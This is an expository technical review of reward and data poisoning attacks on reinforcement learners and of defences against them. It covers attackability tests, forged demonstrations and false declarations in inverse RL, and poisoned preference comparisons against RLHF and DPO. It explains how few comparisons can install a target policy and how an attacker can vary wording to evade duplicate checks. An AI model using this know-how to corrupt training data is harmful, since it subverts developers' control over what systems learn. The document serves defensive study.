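Wang and colleagues worked out the test for linear bandits, which are repeated one-step problems where each action's reward is a weighted sum of its features. In their three-action example from earlier, the target action has features (0, 1) and the other two have (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the target's reward is 1 and the others' rewards are 3 and 1.

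To keep the total change to the rewards small, the attacker has to leave the target's reward at 1. That reward equals the second weight, so the attacker can change only the first weight, α. The rivals' rewards are then 2 + α and 2 − α. Their average is 2, so at least one is always higher than the target's. Weights of (0, −1) would make the target best, but they would lower its reward by 2 in every round.

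Without the third action, the attack needs little total change to the rewards, even over long training. Weights of (−2, 1) leave the target's reward at 1 and cut its rival's to 0. The same would be true with all three actions if the true weights were (2, −1), because weights of (0, −1) would leave the target's reward at −1 and put both rivals' rewards at −2. Attackability therefore depends on the true reward, unlike inducibility with unrestricted weights.

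The attacker looks for a change in the weights, at right angles to the target's features, that makes every rival's reward lower than the target's. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a change always exists when each action has its own separate weight. This holds only if the attacker can lower the rivals' rewards far enough, but Wang and colleagues limit the weight vector's length to 1 in their test. If the target earns −0.9, no rival's reward can go below about −0.44 under this limit, so the attack fails.

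### The test for longer episodes

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the test to linear MDPs with a fixed number of steps H. The reward at step h is φ(s, a)·θ_h, where φ(s, a) lists the d features of the state-action pair and θ_h gives their weights.

The attacker chooses altered weights θ† to solve

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\varepsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad
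& Q^\dagger_h(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ \ge\ \varepsilon + Q^\dagger_h(s,a)\\
& \varphi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta^\dagger_h \ =\ \varphi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h\\
& \lVert \theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2 \ \le\ \sqrt{d}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint requires the Q† value of the target policy's action to exceed that of every other action a by at least ε, at every step and in every state the target policy visits. Q† is the action value under the altered rewards if the agent follows the target policy from the next step onwards.

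The second constraint keeps rewards along the target policy's path at their true values, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows that policy. It does not restrict rewards in states that the target policy never visits.

The third constraint limits the size of the altered weights. Without it, an attacker with a separate reward for each state-action pair could always succeed by making its penalties large enough.

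With the transitions fixed, Q† is linear in the altered weights, so standard solvers can find the largest ε. By the theorem, the target policy is attackable exactly when this ε is positive.

### A positive margin makes the attack cheap

Suppose the solver finds a positive ε. The attacker leaves the reward alone when the learner follows the target policy, and otherwise reports the reward that θ† gives. By the second constraint, the unaltered rewards also agree with θ†, so everything the learner sees is consistent with one environment in which the target policy is best. Each episode in which the learner departs from that policy adds at least ε to its regret R_T, so there are at most R_T/ε such episodes. The third constraint limits how much the attacker changes the reward in each one, so the total change grows no faster than the regret.

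In the opening example, lowering the reward for leaving A to −1.2 gives a margin of 0.2. A learner with a regret of 100 can then leave A at most 500 times, for a total reward change of at most 600. Lowering the reward to −2 requires a larger change per departure but raises the margin to 1, so a learner with the same regret can leave at most 100 times, for a total change of at most 200.

This half of the proof has a gap in states that the target policy never visits. Suppose the attacker leaves the first-step reward for leaving A at 0, and at the second step lowers the rewards for leaving A and for staying in B to −1. The program returns a margin of 1 because it treats an agent in B as staying there. But the agent could leave B for a reward of 0, so moving to B only ties with staying in A. Comparing the target policy with the best continuation after each departure closes the gap, and the problem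 remains convex.

### A negative margin makes it expensive

For the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need a learner that resists influence. They choose LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm with no special defence against corrupted rewards. It fits action values to all its past data by least squares, adds a bonus to actions it has little data on, and takes the action with the highest total.

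Suppose the best ε is negative and a cheap attack on this learner nevertheless works. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The learner follows the target policy in almost every episode, so it visits each state on the target's path a number of times proportional to T.
2. The total manipulation grows more slowly than T. True rewards therefore swamp it on that path, and the learner's estimates of the target's action values approach the true ones.
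3. The learner takes the target's action only if its estimate plus bonus is at least as high as any rival's. The target's bonus shrinks towards zero, so in the limit no rival's estimate can exceed the target's.
4. Those estimates correspond to a set of reward weights that satisfies the constraints with ε of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption.

The last step of the proof also has to satisfy the limit on the weights. The proof therefore makes LSVI-UCB's regularisation, the term that pulls its estimates towards zero, grow during training. This is meant to keep the length of the estimated value-weight vector at or below 1/(2S), where S is the number of states, or ¼ with two rooms. However, the second step of the proof requires the same estimates to approach the true values. If each pair has its own feature, a target policy that earned 0.5 at the last step of an episode would already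 need a weight above ¼. Unless this step of the proof can be repaired, it seems to establish the impossibility result only for small rewards.

### Two steps in the two rooms

With one feature for each state-action pair, the two rooms have d = 4, so each step's weights can have length at most 2. The target policy starts in A and stays there, so the reward for staying in A must remain 0. At the second step, the reward for leaving A must be −ε or less. At the first step, the reward for leaving A plus the reward for then staying in B must total −ε or less.

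The best solution sets the reward for leaving A to −2 at both steps and cuts the second-step reward for staying in B to 0. Its margin is 2, so the test classifies the target policy as attackable.

If a range check keeps the altered rewards between 0 and 1, the best ε drops to 0, because staying in A at the second step earns exactly 0 and leaving can't earn less. A limit on length allows a larger ε because it permits negative rewards. If staying in A earned 0.1 instead, the best ε under the range check would be 0.1, and the attack would need little influence despite the check.

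The result also depends on the starting room. If episodes may also start in B, the target policy collects rewards there, and the attacker must leave the reward for staying in B at 1. The best ε is then about 0.73 under the length limit and −1 under the range check. The margin of −0.1 in the previous section, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report for the counterexample of Rangi and colleagues, likewise requires a lower limit of 0 on altered rewards and some chance of starting in B. Under the length limit, the program would classify the same case as attackable.

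The length limit is somewhat arbitrary. With random starts and three steps instead of two, the best ε in the two rooms is about −0.27, because a penalty of at most √3 is smaller than the sum of two further rewards of 1 in B. Adding five features that are always zero doesn't change the rooms, but it raises the limit from 2 to 3 and the best ε to about 0.83. An operator should replace this limit with whatever restriction the real system enforces.

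Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say their proof also works with a cap on each change to a reward. In the two-step rooms, starting in A, the attacker can induce the target policy with any cap above 0.25, but it needs a cap above 0.5 to do so without changing the reward for staying in A. With a cap between those values, the attacker can succeed only by changing rewards in every episode.

### When the best margin is zero

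The theorem classifies a best ε of exactly zero as not attackable, but its argument for this case covers only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged. An attacker can do better by changing them slightly, so the theorem doesn't show that the range check in the two-step rooms is a complete defence against attacks that take little effort.

Suppose the attacker cuts all rewards in B to 0 and adds a small bonus δ to the reward for staying in A. Every departure from the target policy then loses at least δ. The attacker adds the bonus in every episode, but it can choose a smaller bonus for a longer training run. If δ = T^(−1/4), the bonus is 0.1 for a run of 10,000 episodes and 0.01 for 100 million. The bonuses total at most 2T^(3/4), and a learner whose regret is of order √T in every environment departs from the target policy in at most order T^(3/4) episodes. Both totals grow more slowly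 than T, so the attack satisfies the definition even though the best ε is zero.

Wang and colleagues' theorem has the same problem. If the true weights in their three-action example are (1, 0), the best ε is zero. Weights of (0, −δ) make the target the best action by a margin of δ and change its reward by only δ per round. Their proof assumes that the effect of past manipulation on the learner's estimates fades faster than the learner's bonus for unfamiliar actions. That assumption may fail when the total manipulation is as large as T^(3/4).

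This trick fails when the best ε is clearly negative, because the bonus would have to stay above a fixed size and the total bonus would grow in proportion to T.

### Attackers who don't know the environment

An attacker that doesn't know the true reward has to learn it, which adds to the corruption it needs. Wang and colleagues give an attack whose total corruption over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4) against LinUCB, the standard algorithm for linear bandits, and roughly as T^(4/5) against an algorithm designed to tolerate corruption. The second algorithm's guarantee covers only corruption that grows more slowly than √T, so the attack doesn't contradict it.

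For linear MDPs, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues bound the cost at order d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Sixteen times as many episodes would then cost about eight times as much. The bound has several conditions:

- The learner builds a model of the environment and plans optimistically with it.
- An opening phase of about √T episodes succeeds in making the target policy look best, by a margin of order 1/S.
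- The penalties in the main phase achieve a similar margin.
- All altered rewards stay between 0 and 1.
- The learner meets an assumed regret bound after the switch between phases.

The range condition needs more care than it gets in the proof. The attack raises any penalised reward below 0 back to 0, which would erase the margin in the two rooms, but the proof assumes this is harmless. If the attack's checks fail, the environment may still be vulnerable to another attack.

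### Experiments with learned representations

Few realistic tasks come as linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a method called CTRL to learn features under which a task is approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks and chose a target policy for each:

- Half-Cheetah, a legged robot that should run forwards, had to run backwards.
- MountainCar, a car that should climb one hill, had to climb the opposite one.
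- Pendulum, which the agent should balance upright, had to stay at 90 degrees.

CTRL's training is random, so repeated runs on the same task gave different features and values of ε. For each task, the researchers collected 100 representations that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. They then attacked a learner with each representation for up to 20,000 episodes, using full knowledge of the learned model.

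To judge the outcome, they fitted a straight line to the attacker's early cumulative cost and checked whether the later cost stayed below it. They also looked at behaviour, for example whether the robot's average speed was negative.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: cost slowed | Predicted vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Predicted robust: cost did not slow | Predicted robust: target behaviour did not appear |
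|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions agree well with the outcomes, but in 7% to 12% of the representations labelled robust, the learner still showed the attacker's chosen behaviour. The cost measure is also weaker than the theory requires. An attacker whose cost falls from 1 per episode to 0.5 and stays there would count as having slowed, although its total cost grows in proportion to T.

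The researchers obtained the two classes by stopping CTRL early and tuning its settings by hand until they had enough examples of each. If the robust class contained more poorly trained representations, some learners there may have failed to adopt the target policy because they couldn't learn much of anything. Showing that the same learners master the original task without an attack would help rule out this explanation.

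In separate plots, the distance between the learner's policy and the target policy shrinks towards zero in the vulnerable class and stays large in the robust one. This distance compares the weights of the two neural networks, not their actions. Two networks can behave identically with very different weights, for instance if they have the same hidden units in a different order, so a large distance is poor evidence that an attack failed. The behaviour percentages in the table don't have this weakness.

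The same physical task produced both results, so the test applies to a learned representation, not to the task itself. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not carry over to the original environment, although in their conclusion they write of predicting attacks there. An operator who computes a negative ε for one set of features can't assume that a learner with different features is safe.

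The researchers also tested how errors in the model affect the verdict, using random linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. When the best ε was more than 0.1 from zero, at least 98% of verdicts stayed the same after noise was added to the reward weights. When it was closer to zero, 73% stayed the same at a noise level of 0.1 and 60% at 0.2. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the sign of ε. Noise in the features often did, even at low levels, and the features used in the control tasks were estimates.

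## What false demonstrations and preferences can do

Caps and range checks don't stop an adversary who supplies some of the data an observer uses to infer the reward, because the observer itself then builds the harmful reward. The adversary's gain depends on how the observer combines genuine and false data.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL is a common way to infer a single reward from imperfect demonstrators. The observer describes each trajectory τ by its feature counts φ(τ), such as the number of visits to each cell of a grid, and assumes that the trajectory's total reward is a weighted sum, w·φ(τ). Many distributions over trajectories have the same average counts as the demonstrations. The observer picks the one with the highest entropy, which commits to as little as possible beyond those averages:

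$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(w\cdot\varphi(\tau)\big)}{Z(w)}$$

Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Trajectories with higher rewards are more likely, but worse ones remain possible, so the method tolerates honest mistakes. To find the weights, the observer compares the average feature counts in the demonstrations with the model's. The observer raises the weight of any feature that the model produces too rarely, lowers the weight of any it produces too often, and repeats until the averages match.

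The demonstrations therefore affect the inferred reward only through their average feature counts. If the expert's average is μ_E, the adversary's is μ_A, and the adversary supplies a share δ of the data, the observer matches (1 − δ)μ_E + δμ_A.

### An attack in two grid worlds

Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, builds an attack on this dependence. The adversary knows the transition probabilities, the true reward and the expert's policy. To avoid suspicion, it keeps its average feature counts close to the expert's:

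$$\lVert \mu_A - \mu_E \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Within this limit, the adversary chooses the behaviour with the lowest true return. Both the return and the feature counts are linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem is convex and a standard solver finds the exact answer.

For comparison, Alipanah also contaminated the data with a policy that acts at random and is held to the same similarity limit. Any extra harm from the malicious policy then comes from its aim and not merely from its distance from the expert.

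The experiments used two grid worlds:

- In CliffWorld, the agent has 10 steps to reach a goal worth 10. Each step costs 1 and each cliff cell costs 10.
- In Four Rooms, the agent has 50 steps to find its way through narrow gaps to a goal worth 1. Each step costs 1 and one hazardous cell costs 3.

Each dataset held 1,000 trajectories. Alipanah inferred a reward from them, trained a new agent on that reward, and measured the agent's return under the true reward. The results are averages over 30 random seeds in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms.

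In CliffWorld, replacing 10% of the demonstrations with malicious ones lowered the return about as much as replacing 50% with random ones. Loosening the similarity limit made both kinds of data more harmful at first. The harm from random data then levelled off, while the harm from malicious data kept growing.

Malicious data also did more damage than random data in Four Rooms, but the gap was smaller, and returns stayed fairly high unless both δ and ε were large. Alipanah attributes this to more states, milder penalties and longer episodes, which dilute the effect of a few bad steps. The experiments changed all three at once, so they can't show which one mattered.

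The similarity limits in the two environments aren't directly comparable either. If the features count visits to cells, the counts of two trajectories can differ by at most about 14 in CliffWorld, where trajectories have 10 steps, and about 71 in Four Rooms, where they have 50. The loosest limits in the experiments were 10 in CliffWorld and 30 in Four Rooms, or 71% and 42% of those maximums. Four Rooms may therefore appear robust partly because its limit was stricter relative to the maximum.

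Matching the expert's average features also doesn't make individual trajectories look like the expert's, and an observer who checks only the averages would miss the difference. In a preliminary extension, Alipanah compressed each trajectory with a neural network and plotted the results. The malicious trajectories were visibly separate from the expert's in both worlds, though less clearly in CliffWorld.

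### Why the loss can exceed the shift in features

Alipanah proves that if the new agent reproduces the average features of the mixed data exactly, its true value is

$$(1-\delta)\,V_E + \delta\,V_A$$

where V_E and V_A are the true values of the expert's and the adversary's policies. This can already be a large loss, because a few extra visits to the cliff barely change the features but carry heavy penalties. In CliffWorld, the return falls from roughly 15 with expert data to roughly −80 when every demonstration is malicious and the limit is loosest. On those figures, the formula predicts a loss of about 9.5 from a 10% share. The comparison with random data then means only that a malicious trajectory costs about five times as much as a random one. Alipanah also reports that returns often fall roughly in a straight line as δ grows, which fits the formula.

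But the formula doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, because the new agent maximises the inferred reward and doesn't have to reproduce the average features. A small change in the reward can completely change which behaviour maximises it.

The two rooms show how this happens. Suppose all demonstrations start in A, and a share q of them come from forgers who always stay. An honest expert makes one choice in A and leaves, whereas a forger chooses to stay at every step, which adds up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 discounted choices. "Stay" therefore makes up

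$$\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

of the discounted choices recorded in A. A third of the demonstrators supply half of them. At a discount of 0.99, a forger contributes 100 discounted choices for each one from an expert, so about 1% of the demonstrators are enough to supply half.

If each state-action pair has its own feature, maximum-entropy IRL reproduces these proportions. With λ = 1 and all values V set to zero, the formula for an entropy-regularised expert gives each action an inferred reward equal to the logarithm of its recorded frequency in that room. Let p be the frequency of staying in A. An agent that stays in A forever collects 2 log p, while one that leaves collects log(1 − p) and then nothing, because every recorded choice in B is to stay and log 1 = 0. Staying is therefore better when p² > 1 − p, which means p > 0.618, or q > 0.447.

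| Share of forgers (q) | "Stay" among choices in A | True value from A if the agent matches the features | True value from A if the agent maximises the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 18% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 50% | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.44 | 61% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 62% | 0.55 | 0 |

Below the threshold, retraining removes the forgers' influence completely. Just above it, one more forger in a hundred demonstrators costs the agent everything.

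The similarity limit increases the amount of forged data the attack needs but doesn't prevent the jump. With occupancy shares as features, a forger who always stays is at a distance of 1.22 from the expert. A limit of 0.61 would allow the forgers to stay in only half of their demonstrations, so they would need to supply about 89% of the data instead of 45%.

Alipanah's adversary minimises the value of its own demonstrations, which is the best attack if the new agent matches the features. An adversary that planned for retraining might do more harm with the same share of the data.

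### Intersecting what each demonstrator allows

In maximum-entropy IRL, demonstrators gain influence by being numerous. Kim and colleagues avoid this by keeping only the rewards that fit every demonstrator's declared shortfall, ε_k:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}) = \bigcap_k \Big\{ r : \max_{d}\, r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \,\le\, \varepsilon_k \Big\}$$

Here d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, d ranges over all possible ones, and the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1.

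The proof that the intersection method has an advantage over maximum-entropy IRL uses a choice between one good action and one bad one. One demonstrator takes the good action almost every time and declares a tiny shortfall from optimal performance. Many others take the bad action and declare a shortfall of up to 1. With enough of them, maximum-entropy IRL infers that the bad action is better. They don't affect the intersection method as long as they declare their shortfall honestly, because no shortfall can exceed 1 on this scale, so a declaration of up to 1 rules out no rewards.

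Adding a demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of surviving rewards can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that it strictly shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's declared shortfall is below its largest shortfall under any surviving reward. A simpler condition is also sufficient:

$$\varepsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal{Z}|}$$

where ε′ is the new declaration, |𝒵| is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the new one spends on other pairs. The proof spreads the reward evenly over the visited pairs and gives nothing elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under that reward, while the new one falls short by α/|𝒵|. If its declaration is smaller, it rules that reward out.

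The method is meant for data with no optimal demonstrator. Kim and colleagues give two bounds on the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall, which they call the gap. The first bound uses closeness to the optimal occupancy measure, d\*:

$$\text{Gap} \le \min_{(d,\varepsilon)} \big\{ \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + \varepsilon \big\}$$

The minimum is taken over every weighted average of the demonstrators, with their declarations averaged using the same weights. Several specialists together can therefore make the bound small even if none of them would alone.

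The second bound doesn't need any average of the demonstrators to be near-optimal. Take any reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, where δ is now an error tolerance. Suppose there are a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that makes the optimal policy optimal, such that:

- under r′, demonstrator k's shortfall is at most ε_k and no more than δ below it;
- changing the reward from r′ to r̃ raises the optimal policy's score by more than demonstrator k's.

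The demonstrator's shortfall under r̃ is the sum of the optimal policy's shortfall, that relative increase, and the demonstrator's shortfall under r′. This sum exceeds δ + 0 + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k, so the declaration excludes r̃. If the data allow this for every such r̃, the gap is at most δ. Declarations therefore have to be fairly tight, because a loose one leaves bad rewards feasible.

### Experiments with partial experts

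Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one experiment, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew one portal that no other demonstrator knew. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. They measured the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

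They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. A correct answer was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They measured how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool, averaged over 10 runs.

| Experiment | Intersection method | Maximum entropy |
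|---|---|---|
| Grid, demonstrators know more and more portals (1 to 20 demonstrators) | 0.428 to 0.002 | 0.594 to 0.330 |
| Grid, each demonstrator knows one portal (1 to 20 demonstrators) | 0.389 to 0.043 | 0.564 to 0.550 |
| Arithmetic tools (1 to 5 demonstrators) | 0.637 to 0.752 | 0.323 on average |

The second row is the most impressive because none of its demonstrators ever became good. The arithmetic result is harder to interpret. To choose among the surviving rewards, the method maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average score and that of a known bad policy, which in this experiment wrote "unknown" for every tool. The bad policy thus showed the learner which part of the demonstrations to distrust. The maximum-entropy baseline lacked this information, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of intersecting the sets.

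None of the demonstrators lied strategically. Every declaration was 0.1, a setting the researchers chose, not a claim from the demonstrator.

### What a false declaration does

Kim and colleagues assume that the declarations exclude none of the rewards they hope to recover. A forger can break this assumption with one demonstration policy and one number.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms is equally likely to start in either. The true reward, (0, 0, 1, 0), sums to 1, so it needs no rescaling. Under this reward, the expert scores 0.75 and a demonstrator who always stays scores 0.5, a shortfall of 0.25. Declaring a smaller shortfall excludes the true reward. If the data already include an honest expert who declares 0, a truthful declaration of 0.25 excludes no further rewards, because 0.25 is also this demonstrator's largest shortfall under any reward that fits the expert. In that case, the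 demonstrator's data either exclude nothing further or exclude the true reward.

Losing the true reward doesn't always change the agent's behaviour. If the forger declares 0.2, the reward (1/15, 0, 14/15, 0) survives, and an agent with that reward still moves to B and stays there. If the forger declares 0, every surviving reward makes staying in A and leaving it equally good.

A forger who follows the reverse policy, staying in A and leaving B, can do more damage. Its true shortfall is 0.75, but if it declares 0, the observer must treat both the expert's policy and its reverse as optimal. The two actions in each room must then be equally good. Every reward that remains feasible therefore makes all policies equally good, so this one forger erases everything the observer learned from the expert.

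The observer gets no warning of this. The constant reward (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) satisfies any collection of declarations, so the set never becomes empty. The observer can't detect the problem from the gap either, because the optimal policy has no shortfall under the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. False declarations shrink the set just as honest ones do, and often more, so the observer can mistake a smaller set for progress.

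If an honest expert declares 0, the forger can at most create ties. This limit does not hold in the setting the method was designed for. Suppose the only honest demonstrator always moves and truthfully declares 0.75. A forger who always stays and declares 0 then excludes the true reward but leaves (½, 0, ½, 0) feasible, and the target policy is strictly best under that reward.

When the true shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high values and lowering them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. Monitoring violations can't detect a forger, because a constant reward satisfies every constraint.

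Independent comparisons would work better. Kim and colleagues let the observer require that one demonstrator outscore another by a given amount. If the observer requires the expert to beat the always-stay demonstrator by at least 0.1, a declaration of 0 contradicts that requirement and the feasible set becomes empty. The observer then knows that either the declaration or the comparison is false, but not which one.

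### Learning from preferences

Preferences can also be the main source of data, as they often are for developers of language models. A judge compares two trajectories, or two answers to the same prompt. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates, for two methods, how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a learner adopt a target policy.

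Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward to the comparisons and then trains a policy on it. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that the judge prefers τ to τ′ depend on the difference in their total rewards:

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau)-r(\tau'))}}$$

The second stage usually subtracts a penalty, β log(π/μ), for departing from a reference policy μ, such as the language model before this training. A larger β keeps the trained policy π closer to μ.

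Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips fitting a separate reward. In a one-step problem, the best policy π under the penalised objective is proportional to μ exp(r/β). Solving for r gives β log(π/μ) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the judge compares two answers. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly.

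The attacker knows everything about the environment and the learner, and can produce a pair of trajectories with any chosen difference in features. It adds comparisons without removing honest ones.

For RLHF, let the reward be ω·φ, and suppose the attacker adds n copies of a comparison whose feature difference is z. With no other data and a penalty of (λ/2)‖ω‖² on large weights, the fitted weights satisfy

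$$\lambda\,\omega = \frac{n\,z}{1+e^{\omega\cdot z}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2 = n\,\frac{x}{1+e^{x}} \quad\text{with } x=\omega\cdot z$$

The last fraction is at most about 0.278, so the attacker needs at least λ‖ω†‖²/0.278 comparisons to install weights ω†. Nika and colleagues show that this number, rounded up, is enough.

If the learner has no reference penalty, the attacker only needs weights that make the target policy better than its neighbours by any positive margin. The weights can then be tiny, and a single comparison may be enough.

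### One truthful comparison

A single comparison is enough in the two rooms, and it doesn't even have to be false. Ask a judge to compare these trajectories, both starting in A:

- stay in A for one step, then move to B and stay there, with discounted counts (1, ½, ½, 0);
- move to B, return at once and stay in A, with counts (½, 1, 0, ½).

Under the true reward, the first is worth ½ and the second is worth 0, so an honest judge prefers the first. The difference in counts is (½, −½, ½, −½). A learner with no other data fits a reward proportional to that difference, which is about (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) when λ is 1. This reward is positive for staying and negative for moving in either room, so the learner adopts the target policy. The attacker only had to choose which comparison to ask about, without lying or showing the learner an agent that always stays.

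The learner goes back to leaving A if the judge adds one more honest comparison, reporting that moving to B and staying there is better than staying in A forever. With λ still at 1, the attacker would need 40 copies of the first comparison to outweigh this one.

Nika and colleagues' general bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add likewise grow with the number of existing comparisons. The number needed also depends on what the existing comparisons favour, and is zero if they already lead to the target policy.

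Their constructions use identical comparisons, which an observer could find by looking for duplicates. An attacker targeting a language model could probably vary the wording of the comparisons while keeping their features nearly the same.

### RLHF and DPO compared

With a reference penalty, the attacker needs larger weights to reach a target far from the reference policy. Consider a one-step problem without existing data, and let D be the distance between the target's and the reference policy's parameters. If the reward and the policy use the same features, the required reward weights have length βD. Ignoring the tolerance for a near miss, the numbers of comparisons are then approximately

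$$n_{\text{RLHF}} = \frac{\lambda\,\beta^2 D^2}{0.278}, \qquad n_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\lambda\,D^2}{0.278}$$

With λ = 1, β = 0.1 and D = 10, the attacker needs 4 comparisons against RLHF and 360 against DPO.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy under attack, and that its advantage grows with the target's distance from that policy. In this example, though, the ratio is 1/β² at any distance. The ratio also depends on using the same λ for both methods, although λ penalises reward weights in RLHF and policy parameters in DPO. Setting DPO's λ to 0.01 would bring its number down to 4 as well. A developer therefore can't conclude that DPO is safer without considering how strong each method's regularisation is in practice.

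Existing data weaken the comparison further. Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of existing preference comparisons, so in this example it gives no information once the developer has about 360 of them. They acknowledge that it is informative only when the target is far from the reference policy or the existing dataset is small.

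## How an agent can act when its reward may have been altered

An agent that suspects tampering still needs its reward, because the reward is its only description of the task. If the attacker made the smallest change that achieves its goal, the altered reward still contains information about the original. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* bases a defence on this. The agent finds every true reward that such an attacker could have started from, then follows the policy with the best worst-case score over all of them. Unlike thresholds based on action gaps, which protect only against an attacker with limited powers, this defence allows changes of any size, but it assumes that the attacker never changes the reward more than it needs to.

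### Working backwards from the altered reward

Let r̂ be the reward the agent receives. The agent can identify the target policy π†, because it is the only optimal policy under r̂. The agent knows the transition probabilities, and it assumes that the attacker used the projection described earlier, with Euclidean distance and a margin of ε. It then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ r\cdot d_\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat r = \text{the attacker's projection of } r$$

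where d_π is the policy's occupancy measure. The possible true rewards have a simple form:

$$r = \hat r + \sum_{(s,a)} \alpha_{s,a}\,\big(d_{s,a} - d_\dagger\big), \qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0$$

Here d† is the target's occupancy measure, and d_{s,a} is that of the neighbour that takes action a in state s. The sum includes only neighbours that score exactly ε below the target under r̂, because the attacker had no reason to push any neighbour further down than that. The attacker may have pushed the included neighbours down by any amount, so the agent has to consider undoing a push of every size.

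In the two rooms, take a margin of zero and let both starting rooms be equally likely. The agent receives (1/3, −1/6, 5/6, 0). Always staying scores 0.583 under this reward, and so does the expert's policy. The other neighbour, the reverse policy, scores only 0.25. The attacker can therefore have pushed down only the expert's policy, and the possible originals are

$$(\tfrac13,\,-\tfrac16,\,\tfrac56,\,0) - t\,(2,-1,-1,0), \qquad t \ge 0$$

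At t = 0 nobody altered the reward, and t = 1/6 gives the true reward, (0, 0, 1, 0). The agent doesn't know t, but it knows how each policy's score depends on t. Always staying scores 0.583 − t/2, which falls without limit as t grows, while the expert's policy scores 0.583 + t. The agent therefore follows the expert's policy, moving from A and staying in B. Under the true reward this earns 0.75, compared with 0.5 for always staying.

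### Why the defended agent usually randomises

Every policy's worst case is one of two things. If (d_{s,a} − d†)·d_π is zero or more for each suspect neighbour, undoing the attack can only raise the policy's score, so its worst case is its score under r̂. If any of these products is negative, some possible original makes the policy arbitrarily bad. The agent can therefore solve a linear program:

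$$\max_{d}\ \hat r\cdot d \quad\text{subject to}\quad (d_{s,a}-d_\dagger)\cdot d \ge 0 \ \text{ for each suspect neighbour}$$

with d restricted to possible occupancy measures. A solution always exists, because a policy that never takes the target's actions has no overlap with d† and so satisfies every condition. The agent's true score is then at least its score under the altered reward, a number it can compute.

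The paper illustrates the solution with one state and seven actions. The best action is worth 10, another is worth 9, and the action the attacker wants chosen is worth 3. With a margin of 1, the attacker cuts the 10 and the 9 to 7 and raises the 3 to 8. The conditions require the agent to choose each suspect action at least as often as the attacker's action. The attacker's action has the highest altered reward, so the agent chooses it as often as the conditions allow, which is a third of the time, and splits the rest equally between the other two. The agent averages 7.33 under both the true and the altered reward. It loses 2.67 compared with the best action, whereas always choosing the attacker's action would lose 7.

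The two-room agent also randomises once the margin is positive. With a margin of zero, every policy that stays in B and leaves A at least a fifth of the time has the same worst case. The agent can pick the expert's policy from these because it is the best of them for every t above zero. With a margin of 0.05, the attacker installs (0.4, −0.2, 0.8, 0), under which always staying scores 0.6 and the expert's policy scores 0.55. The agent now leaves A only a fifth of the time. This policy scores 0.583 under the true reward, a third of the way from the target's score to the expert's. The agent stays this close to the target because it must also guard against the possibility that nobody altered the reward.

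The 2021 version of *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* compares this remaining loss with the loss of an undefended agent. If actions don't affect transitions, the defence cuts the loss roughly in half, apart from terms that grow with the margin and the number of states. No defence can guarantee a much better factor than one half. The general bound depends on the environment. In the two rooms, it allows at most two thirds of the loss to remain, and exactly two thirds does (0.167 of 0.25). The bound also requires the defended policy's product to be at least as high as the target policy's for each suspect neighbour. If this condition fails, the defended agent can do worse than the target policy by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the original reward.

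### When the agent doesn't know the margin

The agent can compute the attacker's margin from the altered reward. If an attack of the assumed kind took place, the margin equals the smallest lead that the agent's apparently optimal policy has over any neighbouring policy. But an unaltered reward also has a smallest lead, so the agent can't tell whether there was an attack. It therefore sets a threshold, ε_D, and treats the reward as suspect only if the smallest lead is no larger than ε_D.

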